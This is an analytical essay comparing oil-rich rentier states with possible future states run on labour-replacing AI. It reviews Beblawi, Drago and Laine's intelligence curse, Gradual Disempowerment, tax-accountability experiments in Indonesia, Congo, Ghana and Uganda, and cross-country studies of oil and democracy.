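# Rentier states as a guide to regimes that do not need their citizens' labour

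## What a rentier state is and why it is compared with a state run on AI

A rentier state is a state that gets a large part of its revenue from rents paid by outsiders rather than from taxing its own people. Rent here means income well above the cost of producing what is sold, which is usually oil and gas. The best-known rentier states are the monarchies of the Persian Gulf, but the group also includes Venezuela, Equatorial Guinea (a small dictatorship in Central Africa) and, on looser definitions, Norway. Economists and political scientists have studied these states since about 1970. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in them, as a preview of governments whose economy, army and offices could run on machines, and which would therefore need neither the work nor the taxes of the people they govern.

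Oil states are an awkward guide to how a government would treat its citizens once it could manage without their labour, because they treat their own people so differently. Norway found oil and stayed a rich democracy. The Gulf monarchies support their citizens and import workers who have few rights. Equatorial Guinea leaves most of its people poor, and Venezuela's economy has shrunk by more than half since 2013.

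### Rent, the rentier state and the resource curse

Economists since Adam Smith have distinguished rent from wages and profit. Smith wrote that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is the effect of a high price. The owner of a rich mine, for example, collects whatever the market pays beyond the cost of digging. The World Bank measures oil rent with a formula that Our World in Data (2026) reproduces. The Bank subtracts the average cost of extracting a barrel from its price, multiplies the difference by the number of barrels produced, and expresses the result as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $15 to extract, the rent is $55. In most industries, a margin like that would attract competitors until it disappeared, but nobody can manufacture another oil field, so the margin in oil can last for decades.

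The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. He had in mind countries that regularly receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments, and he counted canal tolls and pipeline fees along with oil. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political economist, made the term well known with a book of 1987. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave four marks of such a state:

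- Rents predominate in the economy. How much is enough he left to judgement.
- The rents come from abroad.
- Only a few people produce them, and everyone else is busy distributing or spending them.
- The government is the main recipient.

Beblawi requires the rent to come from abroad because landlords who live off tenants in their own country need those tenants to be productive. A large enough rent from abroad can support a whole economy that produces very little at home. A government living on taxes from its own AI companies would not meet this requirement, though it might not need productive citizens either if machines did the producing. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify, even if its beaches are a gift of nature, because most of its people work for the money.

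In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, according to Beblawi, oil brought in more than 90 per cent of budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of export earnings but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. Luciani calls such a state "allocative", as opposed to "productive", because its main economic business is handing money out. In Kuwait in the early 1950s the ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, did this by buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with the market. The state later provided free or very cheap schools and clinics. It also gave a government job to most citizens who wanted one, and Beblawi remarked that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being available in their offices during working hours.

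People often confuse the rentier state with the resource curse. The term "rentier state" describes where a government's money comes from, while the resource curse is a claim about the consequences, which differ from writer to writer. A World Government Summit report on economic diversification defines the curse as lower and more volatile growth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion about AI, defines it as worse democracy, development and civil liberties. A state can live on rents without experiencing any of this, so only evidence can show whether rentier states suffer from the curse.

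### What rulers need from people, and how much of it oil replaces

Rulers have usually needed four things from their people: taxes, labour to run the economy that the taxes come from, soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and acquiescence. Acquiescence means, at a minimum, that most people obey most of the time and don't revolt.

Oil revenue can replace taxes almost completely. Beblawi called the budget of a Gulf state in the 1980s a one-sided document because it listed the government's planned spending but almost no taxes on citizens. He thought this made citizens much less demanding about political participation, a claim that has since become a research subject of its own.

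A few per cent of an oil state's workforce can produce the oil, so the ruler's income no longer depends on whether everyone else is skilled or healthy. He still needs people to build roads and staff hospitals, but he can use oil money to hire foreigners, as Gulf states do. He can then do without his citizens' labour, though he still depends on human labour as much as any other ruler.

Oil does even less to reduce a government's need for soldiers and officials. Oil money can pay them, sometimes very well, but it can't replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover, points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services, and that these people can question or refuse an order. A government also has to be careful about hurting the part of the population its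 soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

An oil-rich ruler can use the money to buy the public's acquiescence or to pay police to enforce it. Either way, he has to keep securing that acquiescence every year, under some threat of an uprising or a coup. He therefore does not depend on taxpayers and depends only partly on workers, but he still needs his army, his ministries and a population that mostly keeps quiet.

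### The argument about AI

Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, would go much further. It does not exist yet, so the arguments about it concern the incentives governments would face if it arrived.

In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) start from the premise that states and companies, which they call powerful actors, look after ordinary people for money and power rather than out of kindness. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten powerful actors' hold on power by voting or revolting. In a diversified economy, the money motive does a lot of good. A state that taxes its citizens' output has reason to build schools and roads and to run reliable courts, since all of these raise the output. The same motive led Silicon Valley companies to give programmers free meals and a laundry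 service.

A rentier state gets no such return from investing in its people. Drago and Laine say it invests just enough to get its oil out of the ground and to the port. They think AI is more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who earn rents from it won't need people for revenue. Companies would stop hiring, and states would live on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers. Nobody with resources would then have a financial reason to train people or keep them healthy. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. In response to a common objection, they concede that parents may well go on preferring human teachers, but say this preference doesn't help if nobody has an incentive to fund the school.

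They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil. An oil state needs people to manage the oil and to fill its army and ministries, but AI could do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a long-run reason to build up other industries and a workforce for them. Owners of AI would not have that reason, because AI doesn't run out.

Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when rich states start to rely on AI companies for revenue as other states rely on oil or mining. In 2022 corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining brings in about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

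Norway and the Congo get nearly the same share of their revenue from rents. Yet Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education, while 73.5 per cent of people in the Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to a World Bank estimate that Drago and Laine quote. So a high share of revenue from rents shows at most that a government *could* neglect its people without losing much money. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to a strong democracy and a capable bureaucracy that were there before the oil.

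Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states serve their citizens largely as a by-product of depending on them, and for more than revenue. Elections are the visible form of this dependence. A less visible form, which may matter more, is governments' need for educated workers to compete economically, motivated soldiers to fight, and voluntary compliance to keep order and collect taxes. Governments have granted schooling and political rights partly because of these needs. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate how governments serve their citizens less when they depend on them less. AI could reduce that dependence further by generating tax revenue, automating the police and the army, and taking over part of the drafting and interpretation of laws. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a state that keeps humans in these jobs may fall behind one that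 doesn't, and each replacement can look sensible at the time.

The two accounts differ in how they expect ordinary people to fare. Drago and Laine expect material neglect, in which people at best receive charity and at worst earn less than they need to survive and get no help. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder case, "relative disempowerment", in which crime falls, public services improve and people may be comfortable, but citizens steadily lose influence over the government. In their extreme case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. The mild case resembles Kuwait and the extreme one resembles Equatorial Guinea, so it would help to know why those two countries differ today.

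### How differently oil states turn out

Comparable figures are scarce. As of Our World in Data's July 2026 update, the World Bank's series on resource rents ended in 2021. *Oil revenue*, a country ranking based on World Bank data, has 2021 values for oil but none for Kuwait or Venezuela. Kuwait's last available value, for 2019, comes from IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)*.

Oil export revenue per resident is the nearest substitute for rents per head, but a rough one, because it includes production costs and leaves out oil sold at home. Iran Daily's *Iran’s 2025 oil revenue surpassed $45b, OPEC data shows* reports the 2025 earnings of members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The numbers below for Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are these earnings divided by the 2024 populations in *OPEC Country-Level Data (2024)*, an unofficial copy of OPEC's statistical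 bulletin that also gives GDP per head. Equatorial Guinea's revenue per resident is for 2022 and comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *OPEC Revenues Factsheet* (2023).

The data on oil's share of state revenue are patchier. Drago and Laine give the Norwegian and Saudi percentages without a year. Qatar's percentage is from the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *2021 Resource Governance Index* and includes gas. Sources differ on Kuwait's share. UN Kuwait gives 70 per cent around 2021, though it is unclear what this is a percentage of, and a newsletter from World Population Review gives over 85 per cent. The two figures for child deaths come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. They may not be strictly comparable, because Eibl and Hertog write "child mortality" for Oman and "infant mortality" for Equatorial Guinea.

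| Country | Oil rents, % of GDP (2021) | Oil export revenue per resident, US$ | Oil share of state revenue | GDP per head, US$ (2024) | Child deaths per 1,000 live births (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 6.1 | – | about 30% (no year) | – | – |
| Kuwait | 42.1 (2019) | about 12,200 (2025) | 70% or over 85% | 32,126 | – |
| Qatar | 15.3 | – | 79% (2019, with gas) | – | – |
| UAE | 15.7 | about 6,600 (2025) | – | 50,088 | – |
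| Saudi Arabia | 23.7 | about 6,000 (2025) | 75% (no year) | 35,058 | – |
| Oman | 23.5 | – | – | – | 9 |
| Venezuela | – | – | – | 3,604 | – |
| Equatorial Guinea | 14.9 | 2,777 (2022) | – | 7,889 | 109 |

A dash marks a missing figure. A full comparison would also need poverty rates and scores for democracy or civil liberties, but these are missing for all eight countries. GDP per head is a poor stand-in for a poverty rate because it averages the incomes of people close to the president with everyone else's. The oil rents column excludes gas rents, which were a further 6.9 per cent of GDP in Equatorial Guinea in 2019, 3.8 per cent in Qatar and 2.1 per cent in Norway, according to IndexMundi's *Natural gas rents (% of GDP)*.

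These numbers do not describe 2026 either. Trading Economics lists Kuwait's crude output at only 562,000 barrels a day in April, with a forecast of around 2.6 million for the months after. The UAE produced about 2 million barrels a day that month, against an average of 3.4 million in 2025 according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). The UAE left OPEC on 1 May.

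Even with the gaps, oil's share of an economy does not predict how people live. Oil rents are about 15 per cent of GDP in Qatar, the UAE and Equatorial Guinea. Nigeria and Norway are next to each other in the World Bank ranking, at 6.3 and 6.1 per cent, but Nigeria's GDP per head is $824.

The amount of money per person explains some of this. In 2022 Kuwait earned $23,002 per resident from oil exports, about eight times as much as Equatorial Guinea, so its government could afford more clinics. But money can't be the whole explanation, since Eibl and Hertog put resource rents in Oman and Equatorial Guinea at much the same level, slightly above $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014. Venezuela has the largest proven oil reserves in the world, yet its output fell from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1965 to about 0.94 million in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *10 facts about global oil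 production and exports in 2025* (2026). Its economy shrank from $561 billion in 2013 to around $224 billion in 2025, measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that rentier states "occasionally" produce large safety nets, but write that in many cases the result is abject poverty for all except the few who control the rents. "Occasionally" looks too weak for the eight countries in the table, since Norway and all five Gulf monarchies provide extensive welfare to their citizens. But the eight are not a random sample. The word is also more reasonable if we count people instead of countries, since Nigeria alone has 228 million people, while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait together have about 51 million.

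Other writers on AI have dropped the qualification. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text AI companies bill for. They use rentier states to show why governments might stop caring about citizens. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet "most of their citizens live in abject poverty." They cite economists on the resource curse but give no poverty figures.

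The claim that most citizens are destitute is very hard to believe of Oman, which got child deaths down to 9 per 1,000 births when the Middle East average was 32. Saudi Arabia's GDP per head of $35,058 could hide a poor majority, but it refutes the claim when combined with the government jobs and the free or nearly free schooling and health care that Beblawi described in the 1980s. Much of the hardship in the Gulf falls on migrant workers, who are not citizens. Venezuela fits the claim best, with its low GDP per head and collapsed economy, though it would take a poverty rate to show that most of its citizens are destitute. Its worst years also came as oil production fell, which makes it a strange example of a state too rich in rents to need its people.

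Drago and Laine's list of rentier states has the same three countries plus Norway. Irwin and colleagues leave Norway out of this passage, but later call it a rentier state and present it as a model of good tax administration. Norway uses "norm taxes", which charge a company at a standard rate so that it gains little by misreporting, and Irwin and colleagues would like something similar for AI. Norway should be a difficult case for a theory in which rentier states have no reason to look after their people.

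The worry about AI may still be right. The incentive that Drago and Laine describe is real, and passing a tax while governments still depend on workers may be good advice. But the incentive alone does not determine the outcome. Living on rents removes one reason for a government to invest in its people. In some countries that seems to have been enough to leave most of them in misery, while in others the government built schools and hospitals anyway. If something else explains why one oil-rich ruler builds clinics and another keeps the money, it is important to know what it is, because machines might replace that too.

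## How taxes give citizens a hold on the state

One long-standing explanation for why some governments look after their people is that they need the taxes. A government that has to collect money from millions of households needs their cooperation, and households that pay can ask for something in return. The political economist Mick Moore (2004) described the general idea as an expectation that dependence on broad taxes leads to binding limits on governments and to political representation. If this is right, the trouble with oil states is that they can do without those taxes. But the idea contains several claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

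### The bargain, with the tax and without it

The usual example is early modern Europe, where kings lived partly on land rents and the sale of offices until the cost of war forced them to tax ordinary people. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) recounts how English taxpayers then refused to pay what the king demanded. Their refusals contributed to the fiscal crises of the seventeenth century, and the revolution of 1688 then gave Parliament more power over the Crown.

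In this account, taxpayers have bargaining power because they can refuse to pay, hide what they own or move away. A ruler who wants them to pay willingly has to offer something in return, such as a say in how he spends the money. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) summarises a formal model by Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, which implies that people whose wealth is easy to move should get the best terms. By the same logic, a government living on taxes from a few AI companies would bargain with those companies and have little reason to bargain with anyone else.

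Paying taxes could also make people watch the government more closely, and Paler lists several possible reasons. Losing a dollar usually bothers people more than failing to gain one, so wasted taxes should anger them more than wasted oil money. They may also feel more powerful when taxes make up a larger share of the budget. Or they may care about how much they pay in taxes relative to the services they get, which the political scientist Michael Ross calls the price of public goods. If Ross is right, people who pay high taxes but get excellent services have little reason to complain.

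Finally, a ruler who taxes output gains when output grows. Suppose a road costs $1 million a year and adds $10 million a year to what people produce. A government that takes 20 per cent of output in tax collects an extra $2 million, a net gain of $1 million. At a tax rate of 5 per cent it collects only $500,000 and loses money on the road, even though the country is still $9 million better off. In general, the treasury gains from the road if *t* × *ΔY* > *C*, where *t* is the tax rate, *ΔY* the added output and *C* the cost. This gain is the money motive in Drago and Laine's argument. It weakens as the tax rate falls and disappears when the rate is zero.

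Without taxes, the ruler no longer has to bargain with citizens over money, because they have no taxes to withhold. He also gains no revenue when the population becomes more productive. Both changes follow almost by definition. It is much less obvious that citizens would stop watching the government. They may think of the oil as theirs and resent its theft as much as they would resent the theft of their taxes, and an oil boom may even raise their expectations.

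Not every government that receives oil money taxes less. The economist Brigitte Castaneda studied a legal change in Colombia that moved royalties, the payments that oil and mining companies make for extraction, from some municipalities to others. Municipalities that gained royalties collected so much less tax that their total income did not change. Those that lost royalties collected more, but not enough to make up the loss. By contrast, *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring districts in Indonesia before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them resource revenue, and reports that these districts spent more without lowering local taxes.

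### Whether citizens demand less

Paler ran her experiment in 2010 in Blora, a poor farming district in Central Java. Blora got most of its budget from the central government and also expected substantial oil and gas revenue. She counts both as windfalls, meaning revenue a government receives without taxing the people it governs. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for their time. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah, and the canvasser then took back 4,000 as a simulated district tax, so everyone ended up with the same amount. The canvasser also showed each person where the district's money came from. The windfall group saw that 80 per cent came from transfers, natural resources and other windfalls, while the tax group saw a version in which 40 per cent came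 from taxes.

Half of each group then learned how the district had spent its budget. About 30 per cent had gone to programmes and services for citizens, considerably less than most people had believed. At the end everyone got a postcard on which they could tell the government either that they were satisfied or that it should do a better job. To return it, they had to walk about ten minutes to a mailbox.

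The table gives the results as percentages of participants. "Net complaints" are postcards asking for a better job minus postcards expressing satisfaction.

| | Windfall, not told about spending | Tax, not told about spending | Windfall, told about spending | Tax, told about spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn more about the budget | 73 | 77 | 79 | 85 |
| Returned the postcard | 77 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
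| Net complaints | 71 | 77 | 78 | 75 |

The most solid result is that the tax made people about five points more willing to learn about the budget. It did not make them return more postcards. It raised net complaints by six points among people who had not heard how the district spent its money, but not among those who had. Across the whole sample, the effect on complaints was close to zero. About nine in ten people agreed that they should pay more attention to the district government, whether or not they were taxed.

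The 78 in the bottom row is perhaps the most interesting number. People in the windfall group complained as much as the taxed groups did once they learned where the money had gone. A few facts about the budget affected them about as much as the tax affected people without those facts.

A 40-cent tax on money that a canvasser handed over minutes earlier is milder than a real tax, which might provoke people more. Researchers who reran the data and code behind Paler's 2013 article, *Keeping the Public Purse*, reproduced seven of its eight claims, according to the replication database of FORRT, an open-science group.

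Tests in Ghana and Uganda gave the theory less support. *Taxation without Representation?*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, reports identical experiments on large representative samples in both countries. Participants could sign petitions and donate money for closer scrutiny of government spending. The researchers varied whether the spending was funded by taxes, oil or foreign aid. Roughly half the participants signed and donated in each case, and they were no more likely to do so when the money came from taxes.

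In the published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, de la Cuesta and colleagues offer two explanations. Much of the tax that people in developing countries pay is value-added tax, which is easy to overlook because it is included in the price of what they buy. People may also feel strongly that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source.

Later work supports both explanations to some degree. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in both countries in which people demanded more of the government when they felt more strongly that its revenue was theirs. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that taxes hidden in prices mobilise people much less than taxes they pay directly, and notes that indirect taxes now make up most tax revenue worldwide. Taxes do seem somewhat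 better than other revenue at creating a feeling of ownership. Alvarado et al. (2024) told people in Peruvian mining districts about local budgets of the same size that came either from local taxes or from mining fees. It was easier to influence people's sense of owning the taxes, but even this was difficult because many people knew so little about their taxes.

Beblawi's claim that untaxed citizens become much less demanding therefore looks too strong as a general rule. People can pay taxes without noticing much, and they can feel robbed of oil money they never held. How much they demand may depend less on whether they are taxed than on whether they regard the government's money as theirs and know how much of it there is.

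All of these experiments leave out the ruler's side of the bargain, because nobody in them could withhold money from a government that needed it. Weigel's study in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, comes much closer to capturing it. In 2015 an administrative reform separated a diamond-rich territory from the province around Kananga, which lost 40 per cent of its revenue as a result, according to its finance minister. The governor turned to a property tax that the government had hardly ever tried to collect. An autocratic government thus began taxing ordinary people when other money ran short, much as the kings had done.

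In 2016 tax collectors went from door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. They registered each property, wrote a tax number on the wall and asked for the money. Most owners owed about $2, roughly what a median household earns in a day. Weigel compared 356 neighbourhoods and found that 11.6 per cent of owners paid where collectors came, compared with 0.1 per cent where they did not. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely to attend a town hall meeting with officials or hand in a written evaluation of the government. They did so even though taking part cost them about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Weigel measured this participation on average eight months after the collectors' visits.

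Much of what participants said at the meetings was plain bargaining. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" In 34 per cent of the comments, people explicitly linked paying taxes to better government. Weigel also points out that 86 per cent of the participants in taxed neighbourhoods had not paid, which would fit people who withhold payment while they negotiate. But about 88 per cent of all owners there had not paid, so those who had paid were about as likely to attend as those who had not. Weigel acknowledges that the payers had already given up their leverage. He suggests that the campaign may also have convinced people that the government was now capable of doing something, and so was more worth talking to.

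This was the first time the state had asked most of these people for a formal tax, which may matter. ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, cautions that the experiment cannot show whether people stay as engaged once they are used to paying. Weigel measured what citizens asked for, so the experiment also doesn't show that the government fixed any erosion.

### Whether officials deliver less

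Citizens can demand as much from a government funded by windfalls as from one funded by taxes, and still get less from it. The evidence on this comes mainly from Latin American municipalities.

*Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares Brazilian municipalities with different levels of oil output. Those with more oil had more revenue, mostly from royalties paid by the national oil company Petrobras, and reported spending correspondingly more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes had improved much less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all. An earlier version (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) hints at where some of the money went. The Brazilian media and federal police reported more alleged illegal activity connected with mayors in places with very large oil output.

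Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities instead of oil revenue. The transfers jump when a municipality's population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more money than a nearly identical town just below it. Any systematic difference between the two is probably due to the money. The sample had 1,202 municipalities, according to *Constitutional Transfers from the Municipal Participation Fund*, a summary from the Brazilian research institute IDP. Larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Brollo and colleagues explain the corruption by arguing that voters don't know how much money there is, so a mayor with a larger budget can steal more and still provide what voters expect. Fabio Todesco, who reported on an early version of the paper for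 Bocconi University, writes that incumbents were also more likely to win re-election.

Residents may still have benefited from the money, since public services can improve even as mayors become more corrupt. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Brollo and colleagues say their results are compatible with better public services, and they mention another study in which extra federal money improved education in Brazilian municipalities.

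Using the Brazilian studies as evidence for taxation also leaves a gap in the logic. Both compare more outside money with less, so neither shows that mayors would have spent taxes any better. A town that suddenly collected twice as much property tax might also lose some of it to the mayor.

*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2025) compares what Colombian municipalities do with extra money from property tax and from oil royalties. Municipalities collect more property tax after an official revaluation of local land and buildings, while their royalties rise and fall with the world price of oil. Neither change has much to do with how well the mayor governs, so Martínez could compare the effects of the same amount of extra money from each source. Extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services more than extra royalties did, even though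 the law reserved royalties for spending in those areas. An earlier version, *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016), suggests that voters may know little about money they did not pay themselves, or may not care what happens to it.

This is the best single piece of evidence that taxes lead to better government, but accountability is not the only possible explanation. Property tax is a steady income, whereas royalties can disappear if the oil price falls next year. Even an honest mayor might hesitate to hire teachers with money that could disappear. If so, the problem with royalties would be their volatility, and a steadier windfall would do less harm. It is unclear whether revenue from AI would be steadier than revenue from oil.

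The findings on citizens and officials are reasonably consistent if the main problem is that citizens don't know about the money. Ghanaians and Ugandans were as willing to scrutinise oil money as taxes when someone told them about it and gave them a petition. Indonesians in the windfall group complained as much as the others once they had seen the budget. Ordinarily nobody shows citizens the budget, and a mayor who receives royalties can rely on that. Publishing the accounts might then restore some accountability without any tax, at least where voters can act on what they read.

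None of these studies isolates a mayor's or ruler's own gain from a more productive population. Martínez shows what officials do with money they already have, but not whether they build a school *because* educated residents will pay more tax later. Drago and Laine's argument depends most on this step, which for now rests more on the arithmetic of the road example than on experiments.

### Objections from Herb and others

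In *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005), the political scientist Michael Herb questioned the usual evidence that rents harm democracy. Researchers had typically compared oil states with other countries of the same income and found the oil states less democratic. Herb objected that most of these states would not have had that income without oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, would probably be poor, and poor countries are often undemocratic too. When Herb compared oil states with the poorer countries they might have been, the evidence became much weaker.

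This is a good objection, and it should make us suspicious of any claim that the Gulf would have had parliaments without oil. But it concerns the total effect of oil, including whatever good the extra wealth does. Oil may weaken representative government by removing the need to tax, but also strengthen it by making people richer. If those two effects cancelled out, taxes would still matter.

Ross had tested the tax link more directly in a 2004 cross-country study. Paler reports his finding that countries moved towards democracy when taxes rose relative to government spending. High taxes alone did not have this effect, so people seem to have objected to paying more for the same services. This supports the idea of a bargain, although cross-country studies still disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Paler offered her experiment partly as a way around that disagreement, but a five-point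 effect on people's interest in a budget will not resolve it.

Deborah Boucoyannis, whom Weigel cites, doubts that taxation was much of a contract and stresses how coercive it was. A king with enough soldiers could take the money without offering a parliament in exchange. Tilly, also cited by Weigel, argues that authorities made concessions when ordinary people resisted vigorously. Both can be true, but then a ruler's need for taxes gives people a hold on him only if collecting by force is worse for him than making concessions.

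### From a mayor to a ruler who needs no taxes

Studies within one country give stronger evidence than comparisons between countries such as Norway and Equatorial Guinea. Two Brazilian towns share a constitution, a currency, a legal system and most of their history, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to their revenue.

None of the studies covers a government that can do without its people's money and also faces no limits on how it treats them. A Brazilian mayor who steals oil royalties has to worry about the federal police, and he can't cancel the next election or send the army against his critics. The governor in Kananga was less constrained, since the Congolese authorities cancelled elections in 2016 and 2017, but he needed the tax.

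The states around these towns also continued to depend on taxpayers. A transfer from the capital is a windfall for the town that receives it, but taxpayers elsewhere in the country may have funded it. The studies measure what happens when a government gets somewhat more of its money from one source than from another, so they can't show what happens when it no longer needs any taxpayers. A government that gets a tenth of its revenue from taxes still has some reason to fear a refusal to pay. Losing that last tenth would remove the reason, so it might matter more than earlier losses of the same size.

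I think the local studies probably understate the danger of corruption. If mayors waste windfalls when voters can remove them, a ruler whom nobody can remove should waste more. I am less confident that this holds for public services.

Kuwaitis pay almost no tax and have free or very cheap clinics, so their rulers must have had some reason other than revenue to build them. A monarch who expects to hand the country to his son has longer to benefit from a good hospital, and more to lose if the population turns against him, than a mayor who holds office for a few years and can then leave town with the money.

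## Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

A Kuwaiti ruler may build a hospital to stay in power, and oil revenue makes both hospitals and police easier to afford. Oil could therefore help an autocrat survive, and political scientists have compared countries for more than twenty years to find out whether it does. Much of their disagreement is about which countries and decades to compare.

### Ross's test and his three paths

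In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) ran the first large statistical test, on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He used democracy scores from Polity, a dataset that rates how countries choose and constrain their rulers, and rescaled them from 0 to 10. He checked whether countries with larger fuel exports relative to GDP had lower scores five years later. His model allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and worldwide changes from year to year.

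Countries with more oil scored lower on democracy. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola in the mid-1990s, with fuel exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, lost 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This fits the theory of the rentier state, since farming usually yields little rent and employs many people.

Ross proposed three paths by which oil could hold back democracy:

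- **Rentier path.** The government keeps taxes low and spends heavily on patronage, so people put less pressure on it. It may also use its money to prevent independent groups from forming.
- **Repression path.** People want democracy as much as anyone else, but the government can afford enough soldiers and police to stop them.
- **Modernisation path.** Economic growth usually brings more schooling and more specialised jobs, which make people better at organising and harder to replace. Oil can make a country rich without these changes.

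Ross tested the paths by adding measures of them to his model one at a time. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, its estimated effect should shrink once the model accounts for taxes. Adding taxes reduced the effect by 17 per cent, adding government consumption reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but Ross found no sign that they had more soldiers.

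These measures leave most of oil's apparent effect unexplained. Ross also found that taxes made a difference to democracy a year later, but that the link faded after two or three years. He concluded that people respond to a tax increase right away or not at all. That is hard to reconcile with a bargain that develops over generations, as it supposedly did in England.

More seriously, Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used country fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with itself over time. His main result therefore depended on differences between countries, and oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil.

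### Why controlling for income makes oil look worse

Ross compared oil states with other countries at the same income level. Herb objected to this kind of comparison in 2005, and a small example shows how much his objection can matter.

A model that controls for GDP can attribute a lack of democracy to oil even when oil has had no effect on politics. For example, two countries might each start with a GDP per head of $1,000 and a democracy score of 4. One industrialises over several decades, reaching $10,000 per head and a score of 8. The other finds oil and also reaches $10,000, but its score stays at 4, as it would have if the country had found no oil and stayed poor. Because the model compares the two countries at equal incomes, it attributes the four-point gap to oil.

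The control is suitable for testing whether oil wealth brings democracy as other wealth does, but misleading for judging whether a country would have been more democratic without its oil.

Ross calculated the net effect of oil exports on democracy for a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 per head, the average in his sample. If the country starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year, or $500 per person, its GDP per head rises to $2,220, and oil exports make up 22.5 per cent of that. With Ross's coefficients, the oil lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points and the extra income raises it by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. Using the oil coefficient alone would overstate the loss by more than 40 per cent.

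The correction is larger where oil has transformed the whole economy. Suppose that oil exports are 46 per cent of GDP, as in Kuwait in 1995, and that oil and everything it paid for have raised income fivefold. The same coefficients then give a loss of 1.6 points from the oil and a gain of about 1.5 from the income, so the two nearly cancel out. The fivefold increase is an assumption, but a plausible one for a small desert state.

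Dividing oil exports by GDP also makes poor countries look more oil-rich than they are. The same $500 of oil per person is 38 per cent of GDP in a country that earned $800 per head before the discovery, but only 6 per cent in one that earned $8,000. Poor countries are often undemocratic for other reasons, so this measure can exaggerate the link between oil and autocracy. Later studies often use oil income per person instead.

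### Two centuries of data, or two decades

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that the usual comparisons between countries could not establish causation. Countries have histories and institutions that no dataset measures fully. Bad government can also cause reliance on oil, for instance if a dictator scares away every other industry. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, collecting data going back as far as 1800.

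"Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" graphs resource wealth and democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource wealth rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. The paper also includes a model with country fixed effects, covering 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, in which higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

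Andersen and Ross (2014) reproduced this last result exactly in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's data, but did not accept the conclusion. They compared the graphs to a medical trial without a control group. The oil countries had become somewhat more democratic over time, but countries without oil had democratized much faster. This criticism of the graphs is fair, but it has less force against the model of 163 countries, which included countries without oil.

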